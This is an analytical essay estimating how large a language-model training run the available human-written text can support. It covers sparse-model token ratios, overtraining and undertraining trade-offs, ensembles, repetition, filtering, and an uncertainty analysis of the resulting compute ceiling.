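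This raises the number of tokens per active parameter quickly. For a fixed budget, D = C/(6N), so

r = D/N = C/(6N²)

If the best number of active parameters falls by 42%, the number of tokens rises by 73% and the ratio triples.

### Nesov's argument for a much lower ceiling

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov used these results to argue that text will run out much sooner than the rule of 20 suggests. Nesov read from one of Abnar's charts that a compute-optimal model needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model when 1 in 8 experts is active, and about 6 times as many when 1 in 32 is active. Nesov multiplied the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found for Llama 3 by these multiples to get 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

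A stock of 400 trillion effective tokens can support a training run of at most 8e27 FLOP at 120 tokens per parameter, or 4e27 FLOP at 240. The lower figure is less than a tenth of the best-known estimate. Nesov expected a single data-centre site to be capable of a 4e27 FLOP run in 2026. A 5e28 FLOP run at 240 tokens per parameter would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov thought that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times might "somewhat work", but probably not well.

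The arithmetic is right, but both of the numbers that go into it are doubtful. The baseline of 40 comes from the Llama 3 measurement that Czech and colleagues later found to be too high. With a baseline of 20, the ceilings double:

| Tokens per parameter for a dense model | 1 in 8 experts active | 1 in 32 experts active |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8e27 FLOP | 4e27 FLOP |
| 20 | 1.6e28 FLOP | 8e27 FLOP |

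The multipliers of 3 and 6 come from budgets of at most 1e21 FLOP and may change at larger ones. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity reduced the optimal number of active parameters more at higher budgets. If that trend continued, the multipliers at the ceiling would be larger than 3 and 6, which would strengthen Nesov's case.

### Other measurements for sparse models

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best check on Nesov's numbers because it fits separate trends for dense and sparse models trained on the same text. The sparse models activated about 1 in 13 experts. At 1e21 FLOP, the trends give about 24 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 65 per active parameter for a sparse one, 2.8 times as many. This agrees reasonably well with Nesov's reading of Abnar's chart.

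In Tian and colleagues' fitted trends, b is 0.49 for sparse models and 0.46 for dense ones, so both ratios fall as compute grows, and the dense one falls much faster. At 400 trillion tokens, the sparse model would have about 48 tokens per active parameter and a ceiling of 2e28 FLOP, while the dense model would have fewer than 5 tokens per parameter and a ceiling of 2e29 FLOP. Sparse models therefore need about ten times as many tokens per parameter as dense ones in this comparison, which is a larger multiplier than Nesov assumed. The sparse ceiling is still five times as high as Nesov's lower figure, so the multiplier is of little use without a reliable dense baseline to apply it to.

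These trends come from compute budgets of at most 3e20 FLOP, so extrapolating them to the ceiling is no more reliable than extrapolating the others. But they show that two careful studies can agree about small sparse models and still imply very different ceilings.

In a more recent Amazon study, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters and found the same general trends as Abnar and colleagues. The loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the sparsest that their data covered. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine a best level of sparsity, so it doesn't determine a single best ratio of tokens to parameters either. Hardware sets the limit, because very sparse models need more memory and more communication between chips, which leaves less of each chip's speed for useful arithmetic. In one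 example, with four servers running for five days, models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could no longer complete the planned training.

The optimal ratio also depends on the size of the experts. Sarkar and colleagues had to fit different constants for different expert sizes before combining them in one formula, and they warn that the data don't determine most of that formula's constants individually. For a model with 87.5% of its parameters inactive and experts a quarter of the usual width, the formula gives about 220 tokens per active parameter at 1e21 FLOP, over three times the figure from Tian and colleagues for a model of similar sparsity. But the formula's exponents make the ratio fall so steeply with scale that at 400 trillion tokens the best model would have more active parameters than tokens. That result is implausible, and Sarkar and colleagues don't use the formula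 at anything like that scale.

Memory limits could also keep models from becoming as sparse as Nesov assumed. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, they found an optimal level of sparsity, beyond which the model had too few active parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives an optimal active share of 40% for a model with 30 billion total parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion. Those models would be much less sparse than Nesov's, so the increase in tokens per parameter would presumably be smaller. But the same paper notes that the last gains in quality as the active share approaches these levels are small and expensive, so developers have good reasons to activate fewer parameters.

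The best ratio also depends on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that performance on reasoning tasks was best near 20 tokens per parameter and worsened at lower ratios, while tasks that mostly need memorised facts benefited from more parameters. This ratio seems to count all parameters, not just the active ones, because adding experts lowers it. If so, a sparse model with 20 times as many total as active parameters would do best on reasoning at about 400 tokens per active parameter, and 400 trillion tokens would support only 2.4e27 FLOP of training compute.

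For sparse models, ratios from about 50 to 240 tokens per parameter all have some support. With 400 trillion tokens, these ratios imply compute ceilings from 2e28 down to 4e27 FLOP. I put more weight on the upper half of that range because the lowest ceilings depend on the uncorrected Llama 3 baseline.

Sparsity lowers the compute that the text can support mainly because it makes each FLOP more useful, so a lower ceiling doesn't have to mean a worse model. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on other tests, with less than a seventh of the compute. If something similar held at the ceiling, a sparse run of 4e27 FLOP would produce about as good a model as a dense run of 2.8e28 FLOP on the same text.

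## Choosing a smaller or larger model than the optimum

The compute-optimal split accounts only for training compute, but running a popular model afterwards can take even more. A developer who considers both will usually prefer overtraining, which means building a smaller model and training it on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Overtraining lowers the text ceiling, because each token passes through fewer parameters. A developer with plenty of compute but too little text can instead undertrain, which means training a larger model than is compute-optimal for that text. The run's compute can then go far past the ceiling.

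### When overtraining pays

Running a model needs only the forward pass, so each token that it reads or writes for a user costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in training. If users put I tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NI

Making the model 1% larger raises both terms by 1%, but making the text 1% longer raises only the first. Growing the model is therefore 1 + I/(3D) times as expensive as growing the text, and the cheapest way to reach a given loss satisfies

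a × A/N^a = (1 + I/(3D)) × b × B/D^b

With I = 0, this is the condition for compute-optimal training. If a developer uses 5 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the model is a fifth of the optimal size for its text, which raises the size penalty by 75% (using the refitted exponent of 0.348). The bracket then has to equal 1.75, so I is 2.25 times D. Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore minimizes total compute if users will put a little over twice as many tokens through the model as it processed in training.

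Llama 3 70B had 214 tokens per parameter, or 10.7 times the usual optimum. By the same formula, that ratio makes sense if the model's lifetime use is 3.8 times its training text, or about 58 trillion tokens. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, so a popular model could reach that total fairly quickly. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of this trade-off by Sardana and Frankle for the point that the right amount of overtraining depends on how many tokens the model will generate.

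### A model of the developer's profit

The number of tokens that users want also depends on how good the model is and what it costs. Villalobos and colleagues included both in a simple model of a developer who divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving. The developer charges a price P per token, measured in the same units as compute, and tries to maximise

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

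Demand, I, is proportional to L^(−g) × P^(−h), where L is only the reducible part of the loss and P is the price. The exponent g sets how strongly users respond to quality, and h sets how strongly they respond to price.

With this kind of demand, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of the cost of running the model. Earnings from serving, before training costs, are then proportional to L^(−g) × N^(1−h). Doubling the model's size without improving its quality lowers these earnings by only 7% if h is 1.1, but by half if h is 2. A developer whose customers care a lot about price therefore has reason to choose a smaller model.

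Villalobos and colleagues assumed that g is at least 7. The reducible loss of a compute-optimal model falls only as about C^(−0.15), so with a lower g the extra earnings would not keep up with the cost of training. Their three examples gave very different answers:

| g | h | Most profitable overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 7 | 2 | About 5 times |
| 10 | 2.4 | Rises with compute, about 100 times at 5e25 FLOP |

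They called overtraining by a factor of 5 a reasonable choice. But they picked the exponents to illustrate the range and didn't estimate them from sales, so the model shows why developers overtrain but not how much they will overtrain their largest models. It also leaves out the cost of collecting text, which would favour less overtraining.

Model size can determine whether a developer runs out of compute or data first. With 1e27 FLOP of training compute and 100 trillion tokens, a developer training a compute-optimal model would use all the compute but only 58 trillion tokens. With a smaller model trained at 5 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, using the same compute would require 129 trillion tokens, more than the developer has.

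### What overtraining does to the ceiling

At 100 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion effective tokens support a model with 4 trillion parameters and a run of

6 × 4e12 × 400e12 = 9.6e27 FLOP

or about 1e28, a fifth of the best-known ceiling. Villalobos and colleagues published a lower figure of about 6e27, which corresponds to only 316 trillion tokens. Part of the difference is timing. Overtrained runs use up the stock about a year sooner, when it is smaller. A year of growth at 7% doesn't explain all of it, though, since it would bring 400 trillion tokens down to 374 trillion, enough for 8.4e27 FLOP. The rest may come from the projections themselves. They based the overtraining scenario on expected growth in compute alone, while the 5e28 estimate also used the historical trend in the size of datasets.

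Many developers overtrain by much more than 5 times. The table below includes two sparse models from 2025. The largest Qwen 3 model has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on 40 trillion. The last two columns show the largest run that 400 trillion effective tokens could support at each model's ratio.

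| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters at the ceiling | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | About 40 | 10 trillion | 2.4e28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 1.9 trillion | 4.5e27 |
| Qwen 3 (largest) | 1,640 | 0.24 trillion | 5.9e26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 0.21 trillion | 5.1e26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,350 | 0.17 trillion | 4.1e26 |

Sparse models need more tokens per active parameter than dense ones, but Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout were still trained with ratios about 7 and 10 times the highest optimum considered earlier, 240. Kim and colleagues describe training on 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice for models that have to be cheap to run. In the Llama 3 family, tokens per parameter fall steeply as model size increases, which supports assuming little or no overtraining for the largest runs.

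The low ceilings in the table apply to small models. A developer who has trained a model with 170 billion parameters on all 400 trillion tokens can't improve it much with more training, but can still train a model with 20 trillion parameters on the same text, using 4.8e28 FLOP as before. Overtraining is a commercial choice that developers make partly because text has been easier to get than compute, and they can stop if that changes.

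Overtraining makes the model only slightly worse for the same training compute. Under the refitted loss formula, a run of 9.6e27 FLOP at 100 tokens per parameter ends with a loss about 0.002 higher than a run at 20, and the model has fewer than half as many parameters (4 trillion instead of 8.9 trillion), so it takes less compute to run. The main drawback of overtraining is that it uses more text, 400 trillion tokens instead of 179 trillion.

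### A larger model on the same text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much a developer who has run out of text could gain from a larger model. They took the loss formula with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues had refitted, fixed D at 300 trillion tokens, and let N grow.

With those constants, the data penalty is 0.0106 and does not change. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 15 trillion parameters and a size penalty of 0.0126, so 54% of the reducible loss comes from the model's limited size. (At the formula's own optimum of 14 tokens per parameter, the share is 51%.) An infinitely large model would remove all of that part and none of the rest. Here is what finite models would remove:

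| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss removed | Equally good compute-optimal run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 2.7e28 | 0% | 2.7e28 |
| 150 trillion | 2.7e29 | 30% | 2.0e29 |
| 1,500 trillion | 2.7e30 | 43% | 6.5e29 |
| 15,000 trillion | 2.7e31 | 49% | 1.2e30 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 54% | 2.2e30 |

The last column gives the compute-optimal run that would reach the same loss if fresh text were unlimited. The infinitely large model matches a compute-optimal run of 2.2e30 FLOP, about 80 times the original ceiling. That run would need 2,100 trillion tokens, seven times as much text as the infinitely large model needs to reach the same loss.

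The returns fall quickly. The first tenfold increase in compute improves the model as much as a 7.3-fold increase under ordinary scaling, the second as much as a 3.3-fold increase, and the third 1.9-fold. A thousandfold increase therefore gives only a 46-fold gain out of a maximum of 80, so the gain of up to 100 times that Villalobos and colleagues reported is slightly high. They expected undertraining to keep models improving for another three to six years, more slowly each year.

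For the runs that are likely this decade, the loss from undertraining looks small. On 300 trillion effective tokens, the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would train a model with 111 trillion parameters. According to the formula, that model would match a compute-optimal one trained with 1.6e29 FLOP, so the shortage of text would waste only about a fifth of the compute. The model would also have two to three times as many parameters as a compute-optimal one, so each token would cost the developer two to three times as much to process after training. Developers overtrain models to reduce this expense.

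All of this depends on a formula in which a larger model is always better. Bryant and Liu object that real models don't behave that way. In their own formula, any fixed amount of text has a best model size, and beyond that size the lowest reachable loss rises, even with unlimited compute. They saw the same pattern in models that recognise handwritten digits, where the best model for 60,000 training images had only about 250,000 parameters.

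The effective token count includes repeated tokens, so it understates how many parameters the model has per unique token. If the 300 trillion effective tokens are 100 trillion unique tokens counted three times, the model with 111 trillion parameters has 1.1 parameters per unique token, compared with 0.05 for a compute-optimal model trained on a single pass. The loss formula was fitted mostly to models with ratios much closer to 0.05, so it needs testing at 1.1.

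### Experiments with little text and plenty of compute

Researchers can run this test with little compute by deliberately limiting the training text. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained with strong weight decay had 7 parameters per unique token and still outperformed the smaller ones. It had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for 8 epochs on 200 million unique tokens, which took about 1.3e19 FLOP. That is 124 times the text ceiling for those tokens, counting each as three effective tokens and assuming 20 effective tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's runs without weight decay, more compute stopped helping at about 3.5 times the ceiling.

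Lovelace and colleagues found a similar contrast with 500 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, raising compute from 2e19 to 3e19 FLOP increased perplexity from 17.7 to 18.2. Ten times as much weight decay lowered it to 16.6.

Weight decay is not the only setting that matters. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, and the noise seems to discourage memorisation. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. These were the best losses:

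| Parameters | 512 sequences per batch | 64 sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the parameters from 474 million to 1.5 billion lowers the loss by only 0.01 with the larger batches, which are typical for models of this size, and by 0.12 with the smaller ones. The refitted loss formula predicts a drop of 0.15. The largest model has 1.5 parameters per unique token, close to the 1.1 of the hypothetical run of 2e29 FLOP, so this is the most relevant test of the undertraining calculation so far. The predicted drop is fairly accurate if the developer tunes the training for repeated text, and far too large if not.

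At higher ratios, the formula becomes too optimistic even with good tuning. Kim and colleagues fitted their losses with the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. With this curve, a tenfold larger model removes about 90% of the remaining size penalty, compared with 55% under the refitted formula. By 1.4 billion parameters, only 0.04 is left to gain from size. The refitted formula still has a size penalty of 0.32 at that point. Undertraining therefore brings its benefits sooner than the toy calculation suggests, but also runs out sooner.

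If the same ratios held for 100 trillion unique tokens, making the model larger would mostly stop helping somewhere between 100 and 1,000 trillion parameters. Training models of that size for three epochs would take about 2e29 to 2e30 FLOP, which is below the saturation point of 3e30 to 3e31 FLOP that Villalobos and colleagues suggested. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments used at most a few billion unique tokens.

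### Training several models instead of one

When a single model stops improving, a developer can train several and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues found that three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss together than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that, with 200 million training tokens, the loss would fall to 3.17 as the number and size of the models increased without limit, compared with 3.43 for a single model and 3.75 for ordinary training.

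In Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, four small models trained on 100 million tokens had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same compute. Their theory explains the advantage by splitting a model's error into two parts. One part depends on the random choices made in training a particular model, and the other comes from the limited text that all the models share. For K models,

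error = shared part + individual part / K

In the simplified models they analysed, training for too long increases the part of the error that is specific to each model. Averaging across models reduces this part, so each model can usefully train for longer. The part of the error that all the models share remains however many the developer trains, so ensembles can make up for a shortage of text only up to a point.

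Kim and colleagues' best actual ensemble, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that ordinary training would need 3.75 times as much text to match. For the unlimited version, the figure was 5.17 times. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the advantage stays about the same as the text grows. *q0* (2026) later reported a figure of 12.9 times on only 100 million tokens, from training a varied population of models for hundreds of epochs. It used a different baseline, so its figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

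These factors show that a developer can get much more out of a given text than ordinary training does. However, they compare the best results achievable with very large amounts of compute, while the text ceiling describes a run that uses compute efficiently. Multiplying the effective stock by one of them and squaring the result would therefore overstate the ceiling, which would rise 27-fold for a factor of 5.17.

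Ensembles take a lot of compute to run because every member has to process each token, but distillation can remove most of that compute. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the output of an existing one. Kim and colleagues trained a student with 300 million parameters on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight models, each the same size as the student. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model and took an eighth of the compute to run.

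This also weakens the connection between overtraining and the text ceiling. A developer who wants to serve a small model could train a much larger model or an ensemble on the human-written text, then train the small model on generated text. The small model might still process thousands of tokens per parameter, but most of those tokens wouldn't have to come from the public stock. So far, the evidence that this works so well comes from a teacher trained on 200 million tokens.

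Time may become a problem before compute does. Small batches have to follow one another, so adding chips shortens training only up to a point. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. Coming close to its lowest possible loss would take about 214 epochs and 340 million parameter updates. At 2.1 seconds each, that is 22.6 years on about 6,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Spreading the model over eight times as many chips might make training 3.75 times faster, but it would still take six years. Min offers these numbers only as an illustration. The run would use about 9e26 FLOP, much less than the compute at the published ceilings. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept some of the overfitting that small ones prevent.

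### Nesov's run of 5e29 FLOP

In 2026 Nesov used small experiments of this kind to roughly estimate what a training run at ten times the best-known ceiling would require. With 5e29 FLOP and 240 tokens per active parameter, a compute-optimal sparse model would have 19 trillion active parameters and need about 4,500 trillion tokens. Nesov thought developers might find 180 trillion unique tokens, a twenty-fifth of that amount, with about half coming from sources other than text.

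Nesov's solution was to divide the shortage equally between repetition and model size. The developer makes five passes over the data and trains a model five times larger than the optimum, with 93 trillion active parameters. The compute stays the same:

6 × 93e12 × 5 × 180e12 = 5.0e29 FLOP

Under the same rule, smaller runs require smaller compromises. With 200 trillion unique tokens, a run of 2e28 FLOP, which Nesov expected in 2028, would be short of data by a factor of 4.5. Training a model about twice the optimal size for about two epochs would cover the shortage.

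The rule comes from experiments published in May 2026, apparently those of Lovelace and colleagues, at about 1e19 FLOP. Applying it to 5e29 FLOP means extrapolating over more than ten orders of magnitude, and Nesov acknowledged that the measurements were not very convincing at that scale. Nesov found the number of epochs somewhat reassuring, since five is already a familiar choice when text is scarce.

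Even at small scale, an equal split only roughly describes the results. With 250 million unique tokens and 1e19 FLOP, the text is 23 times too short for a run at 20 tokens per parameter, almost the same shortage as in Nesov's example. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, the best choice was 1 billion parameters and 6 epochs with strong weight decay, but 3 billion and 2 epochs with the usual amount. These models are about 3.5 and 10 times the optimal size. The smaller model did much better, so Nesov's factor of 5 is plausible for a well-regularised run, but the right split depends on the training method.

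The run is not unusually large for the amount of text it uses. It takes about 70 times the compute of the text ceiling for 180 trillion unique tokens, counting each token as three and using Nesov's ratio of 240. Kim and colleagues' largest model exceeded its own ceiling by a larger factor and still performed better than their smaller models.

But their model was dense, as were those of Lovelace and colleagues, whereas Nesov's would be sparse, with about 2,800 trillion total parameters. It would have 0.5 active parameters per unique token, which looks safe, but more than 15 total parameters per unique token, over twice the highest ratio that Kim and colleagues tested. If the inactive parameters also help a model memorise its training text, training for five epochs could do much more harm than the experiments on dense models suggest. Min considers sparse models one of the most important gaps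 in this research and expects them to change the results.

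## Which assumptions move the ceiling most

A raw stock of 520 trillion tokens, a usable fraction of 20%, a repetition multiplier of 3.9 and 20 tokens per parameter give 406 trillion effective tokens and a ceiling of 4.9e28 FLOP. These assumptions are a convenient central case because the result is close to the best-known figure of 5e28. Villalobos and colleagues reached almost the same effective stock with a multiplier of about 3 and four years of growth. In the formula, growth of 31% has the same effect as raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.9.

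The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other three at their central values.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Ceiling at low value (FLOP) | Ceiling at high value (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock (S) | 130 trillion | 2,100 trillion | 3.1e27 | 8.0e29 | 261 |
| Usable fraction (q) | 10% | 40% | 1.2e28 | 2.0e29 | 16 |
| Tokens per parameter (r) | 20 | 240 | 4.9e28 | 4.1e27 | 12 |
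| Repetition multiplier (m) | 3 | 5 | 2.9e28 | 8.1e28 | 2.8 |

The range for r is almost as wide as the range for S (12-fold against 16-fold), but r moves the ceiling far less because the formula squares S. The central value of r is the lowest in its range, so changing r can only lower the ceiling. With 9 tokens per parameter, as DeepSeek's current data imply for a dense model, the ceiling would be 1.1e29 FLOP.

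### Combining the four ranges

Setting all four inputs to their worst values gives a ceiling of 3.8e25 FLOP, the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Setting them all to their best values gives 5.3e30 FLOP. Neither result is useful, because four independent guesses are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction.

A better method is to treat each range as a 95% interval and assume that the inputs are independent and log-normal. The logarithm of the ceiling is then a sum of independent terms, and the variance of such a sum (its standard deviation squared) is the sum of the variances. For the stock, the calculation goes like this:

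1. The top of the range is 16.2 times the bottom, which is 1.208 powers of ten.
2. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.308 powers of ten.
3. The ceiling has an elasticity of 2 with respect to the stock, so the standard deviation doubles to 0.616.
4. The square of 0.616 is 0.380, the stock's contribution to the variance.

The other inputs work the same way, except that r has an elasticity of −1. The minus sign disappears on squaring.

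| Input | Middle of range | Width (powers of ten) | Standard deviation | Times elasticity | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 522 trillion | 1.208 | 0.308 | 0.616 | 0.380 | 68% |
| q | 20% | 0.602 | 0.154 | 0.307 | 0.094 | 17% |
| r | 69 | 1.079 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.076 | 13% |
| m | 3.9 | 0.222 | 0.057 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 2% |

The variances add up to 0.563, and the square root of that is 0.75. The 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 × 0.75 = 1.47 powers of ten in each direction, a factor of about 30. The median comes from the middle values, which give 405 trillion effective tokens and 69 tokens per parameter:

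6 × (405e12)² / 69 = 1.4e28 FLOP

So the interval runs from about 5e26 to 4e29 FLOP.

The median is below 5e28 only because of r. With r fixed at 20, the median would be 4.9e28 and the interval would still run from 2e27 to 1.1e30. Treating r as a single uncertain number from 20 to 240 is also a bit artificial, since a developer knows whether a model is dense or sparse. The more credible dense estimates (9 to 30) give a median of 6e28, and the sparse ones (50 to 240) give 9e27. Both intervals extend by a factor of about 25 on either side of the median, so choosing an architecture shifts the median a lot but hardly narrows the interval.

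Most of the uncertainty in the ceiling comes from the stock, and most of the stock's uncertainty comes from the number of web pages. The interval for Google's index, 100 to 1,200 billion pages, contributes about 0.30 to the variance, more than q, r and m together. Measuring the stock to within a factor of two would reduce the uncertainty in the ceiling from a factor of 30 either way to a factor of 11. Knowing q exactly would reduce it only to 22, and knowing m exactly only to 28.

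The bottom of the interval is too low, because part of it is inconsistent with existing datasets. The ranges for S and q imply a 7% chance that there are fewer than 32 trillion unique usable tokens, but FineWeb, HPLT and the open PDF pool together already contain roughly that many. Cutting off that part of the distribution raises the bottom of the interval to about 1e27 FLOP and the median by at most a quarter.

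The ranges used here give a 90% interval of 108 to 1,500 trillion tokens for the effective stock, compared with the 100 to 1,000 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues published. At 20 tokens per parameter, the upper limits would support 6.9e29 and 3e29 FLOP, respectively.

### A wider range for repetition

The multiplier has the smallest share of the variance, but that is because Villalobos and colleagues cut the top of its range from 15 to 5. With the original range of 3 to 15, its variance is ten times as large and the order changes:

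| Input | Share with m from 3 to 5 | Share with m from 3 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 68% | 56% |
| m | 2% | 19% |
| q | 17% | 14% |
| r | 13% | 11% |

The median rises to 4.3e28 FLOP and the interval widens to a factor of 41 either way, from 1e27 to 1.7e30.

The narrower range is still more sensible for an efficient run, but the 2% share depends on developers stopping after about five passes. That share doesn't show that the value of repetition has been measured precisely.

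### Inputs that depend on each other

The inputs aren't independent, although the calculation so far treats them as if they were. Raising S, q or m raises the ceiling, so if two of them tend to move in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel and the interval narrows. Raising r lowers the ceiling, so the interval narrows if r tends to rise together with one of the other inputs.

In the simulation behind its 2030 article, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the stocks of text, images and video, reasoning that if one is large the others probably are too. Its list of correlations doesn't include one between the stock of text and its quality, or between quality and the number of epochs.

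The next table shows how much such links could matter. Each row adds one correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 to the calculation above, which otherwise gives a factor of 30. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured these correlations.

| Inputs | Correlation | Possible reason | Interval (factor either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and q | Negative | A wider stock contains worse text | 16 |
| S and r | Positive | Worse text favours smaller models | 17 |
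| q and r | Positive | Looser filters let in worse text | 23 |
| q and m | Negative | Developers repeat strictly filtered text more | 27 |
| m and r | Positive | Longer training tolerates more passes | 27 |
| m and r | Negative | Sparse models tolerate fewer passes | 32 |

The correlation between the stock S and the usable fraction q probably matters most, because those inputs have the largest variances. For example, Villalobos and colleagues expected social media posts to be substantially worse than ordinary web pages. Extending the stock from the indexed web to the 3,100 trillion tokens of the whole web would raise the ceiling 36-fold if the usable fraction stayed at 20%. If only 5% of the added text were usable, the ceiling would rise fivefold.

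The correlations involving r are based on DeepSeek's suggestion that better text favours larger models. They are probably much weaker than 0.5, because most of the range for r comes from sparsity rather than text quality.

A larger stock may also contain less distinct information per token. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that descriptions of 10,000 different churches differ only superficially, so a model learning to work out a building's purpose gets the same exercise 10,000 times. Another commenter replied that even text without new ideas is useful because it repeats the rarest ideas, which a model might otherwise see too seldom to learn.

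*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) provides some evidence for the first view. It reports that as models become more capable, they respond to texts with the same meaning, such as translations, more as if they were exact copies, while small models respond mainly to shared words. Near-matches in meaning also become much more common than a simple trend predicts once a collection reaches hundreds of billions of tokens. In controlled training runs, a limited supply of distinct documents hurt small models only mildly, but the damage grew rapidly with model size. Comparing wording to remove copies would miss this kind of repetition. If the repetition continues to grow with scale, the effective stock is smaller than S × q × m, especially when S is large. That would lower the median as well as narrow the interval.

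### Filtering and repetition

The evidence that better text can usefully be repeated more times is weak. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared three web datasets filtered to different standards and found that repetition lost its value at a similar rate in all of them. Lovelace and colleagues found that overfitting began after about as many passes on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu as on ordinary FineWeb. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixed filtered and unfiltered web text in five proportions. Dense models may have deteriorated slightly faster with repetition when at least half the text was unfiltered, but sparse models showed no clear difference.

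The kind of text matters more. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens from each. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code had risen well above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. In general, sources with more predictable word frequencies tolerated less repetition. A filter that keeps prose and removes code could therefore raise m, and one that keeps code and removes prose could lower it, even if both keep the same share of the text.

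A better reason to expect a negative correlation between q and m is that developers choose them together. A developer who needs more training text can either make another pass over the best pages or include worse ones. *InfoLaw* (2026) proposes a scaling law in which the benefit of high-quality text falls with each repeat until it approaches that of low-quality text the model has not seen. A sensible developer would switch to the worse text around that point.

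Three experiments give a rough idea of where it is:

- Fang and colleagues made ten passes over DCLM-Baseline and compared this with one pass over a dataset ten times as large, from which DCLM-Baseline takes the best tenth. With weight decay adjusted for repetition, ten passes over the better text gave higher scores on a set of 22 tasks. This held across the compute budgets they tested.
- Jha and colleagues compared 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over raw text from DCLM-Pool. This time the raw text was better, though they expected a moderate filter with fewer repeats to beat both.
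- *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar reversal for models trained on images with captions. A filter that kept 10% of the data helped at first, but unfiltered data overtook it once the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times.

These comparisons used different data and models, so the turning point could easily be outside the range of 10 to 32 passes at the scale of the ceiling. Still, they suggest that a developer could filter more strictly than the central case assumes and make up for it with more passes. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 7.8 times as much fresh text. Keeping 10% of the stock and making ten passes therefore yields as many effective tokens as keeping 20% with a multiplier of 3.9.

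The variance calculation ignores a developer's option to make more passes over the text or loosen the filter. It treats 10% usable text with a multiplier of 3 as a possible outcome, although a developer in that position would use this option. The low end of the interval is therefore too low for effective tokens, although extra passes would make the actual run use more compute than the ceiling counts.

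### Filtering at very high compute

The usable fraction also depends on how much compute the developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. They trained models of several sizes on the original sample and on each filtered version, for many passes if necessary. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

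Mohri and colleagues then increased the amount of text and compared the unfiltered pool with a version filtered like RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass with 670 million tokens, three passes with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. They extrapolated to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool and predicted that training without a filter would become better at around 1e30 FLOP.

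Taken at face value, this would make q equal to 1, but only for a run well beyond the text ceiling. Even if all 240 trillion tokens were usable and counted 3.9 times, the ceiling at r = 20 would be only 2.6e29 FLOP. Mohri and colleagues obtained their prediction in two ways, one assuming four passes over the pool and the other assuming 600 tokens per parameter. By C = 6ND, a 1e30 FLOP run with four passes would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters on fewer than 6 tokens per parameter. With 600 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 42 passes. Neither run would be close to efficient, so a developer at the ceiling would probably still filter.

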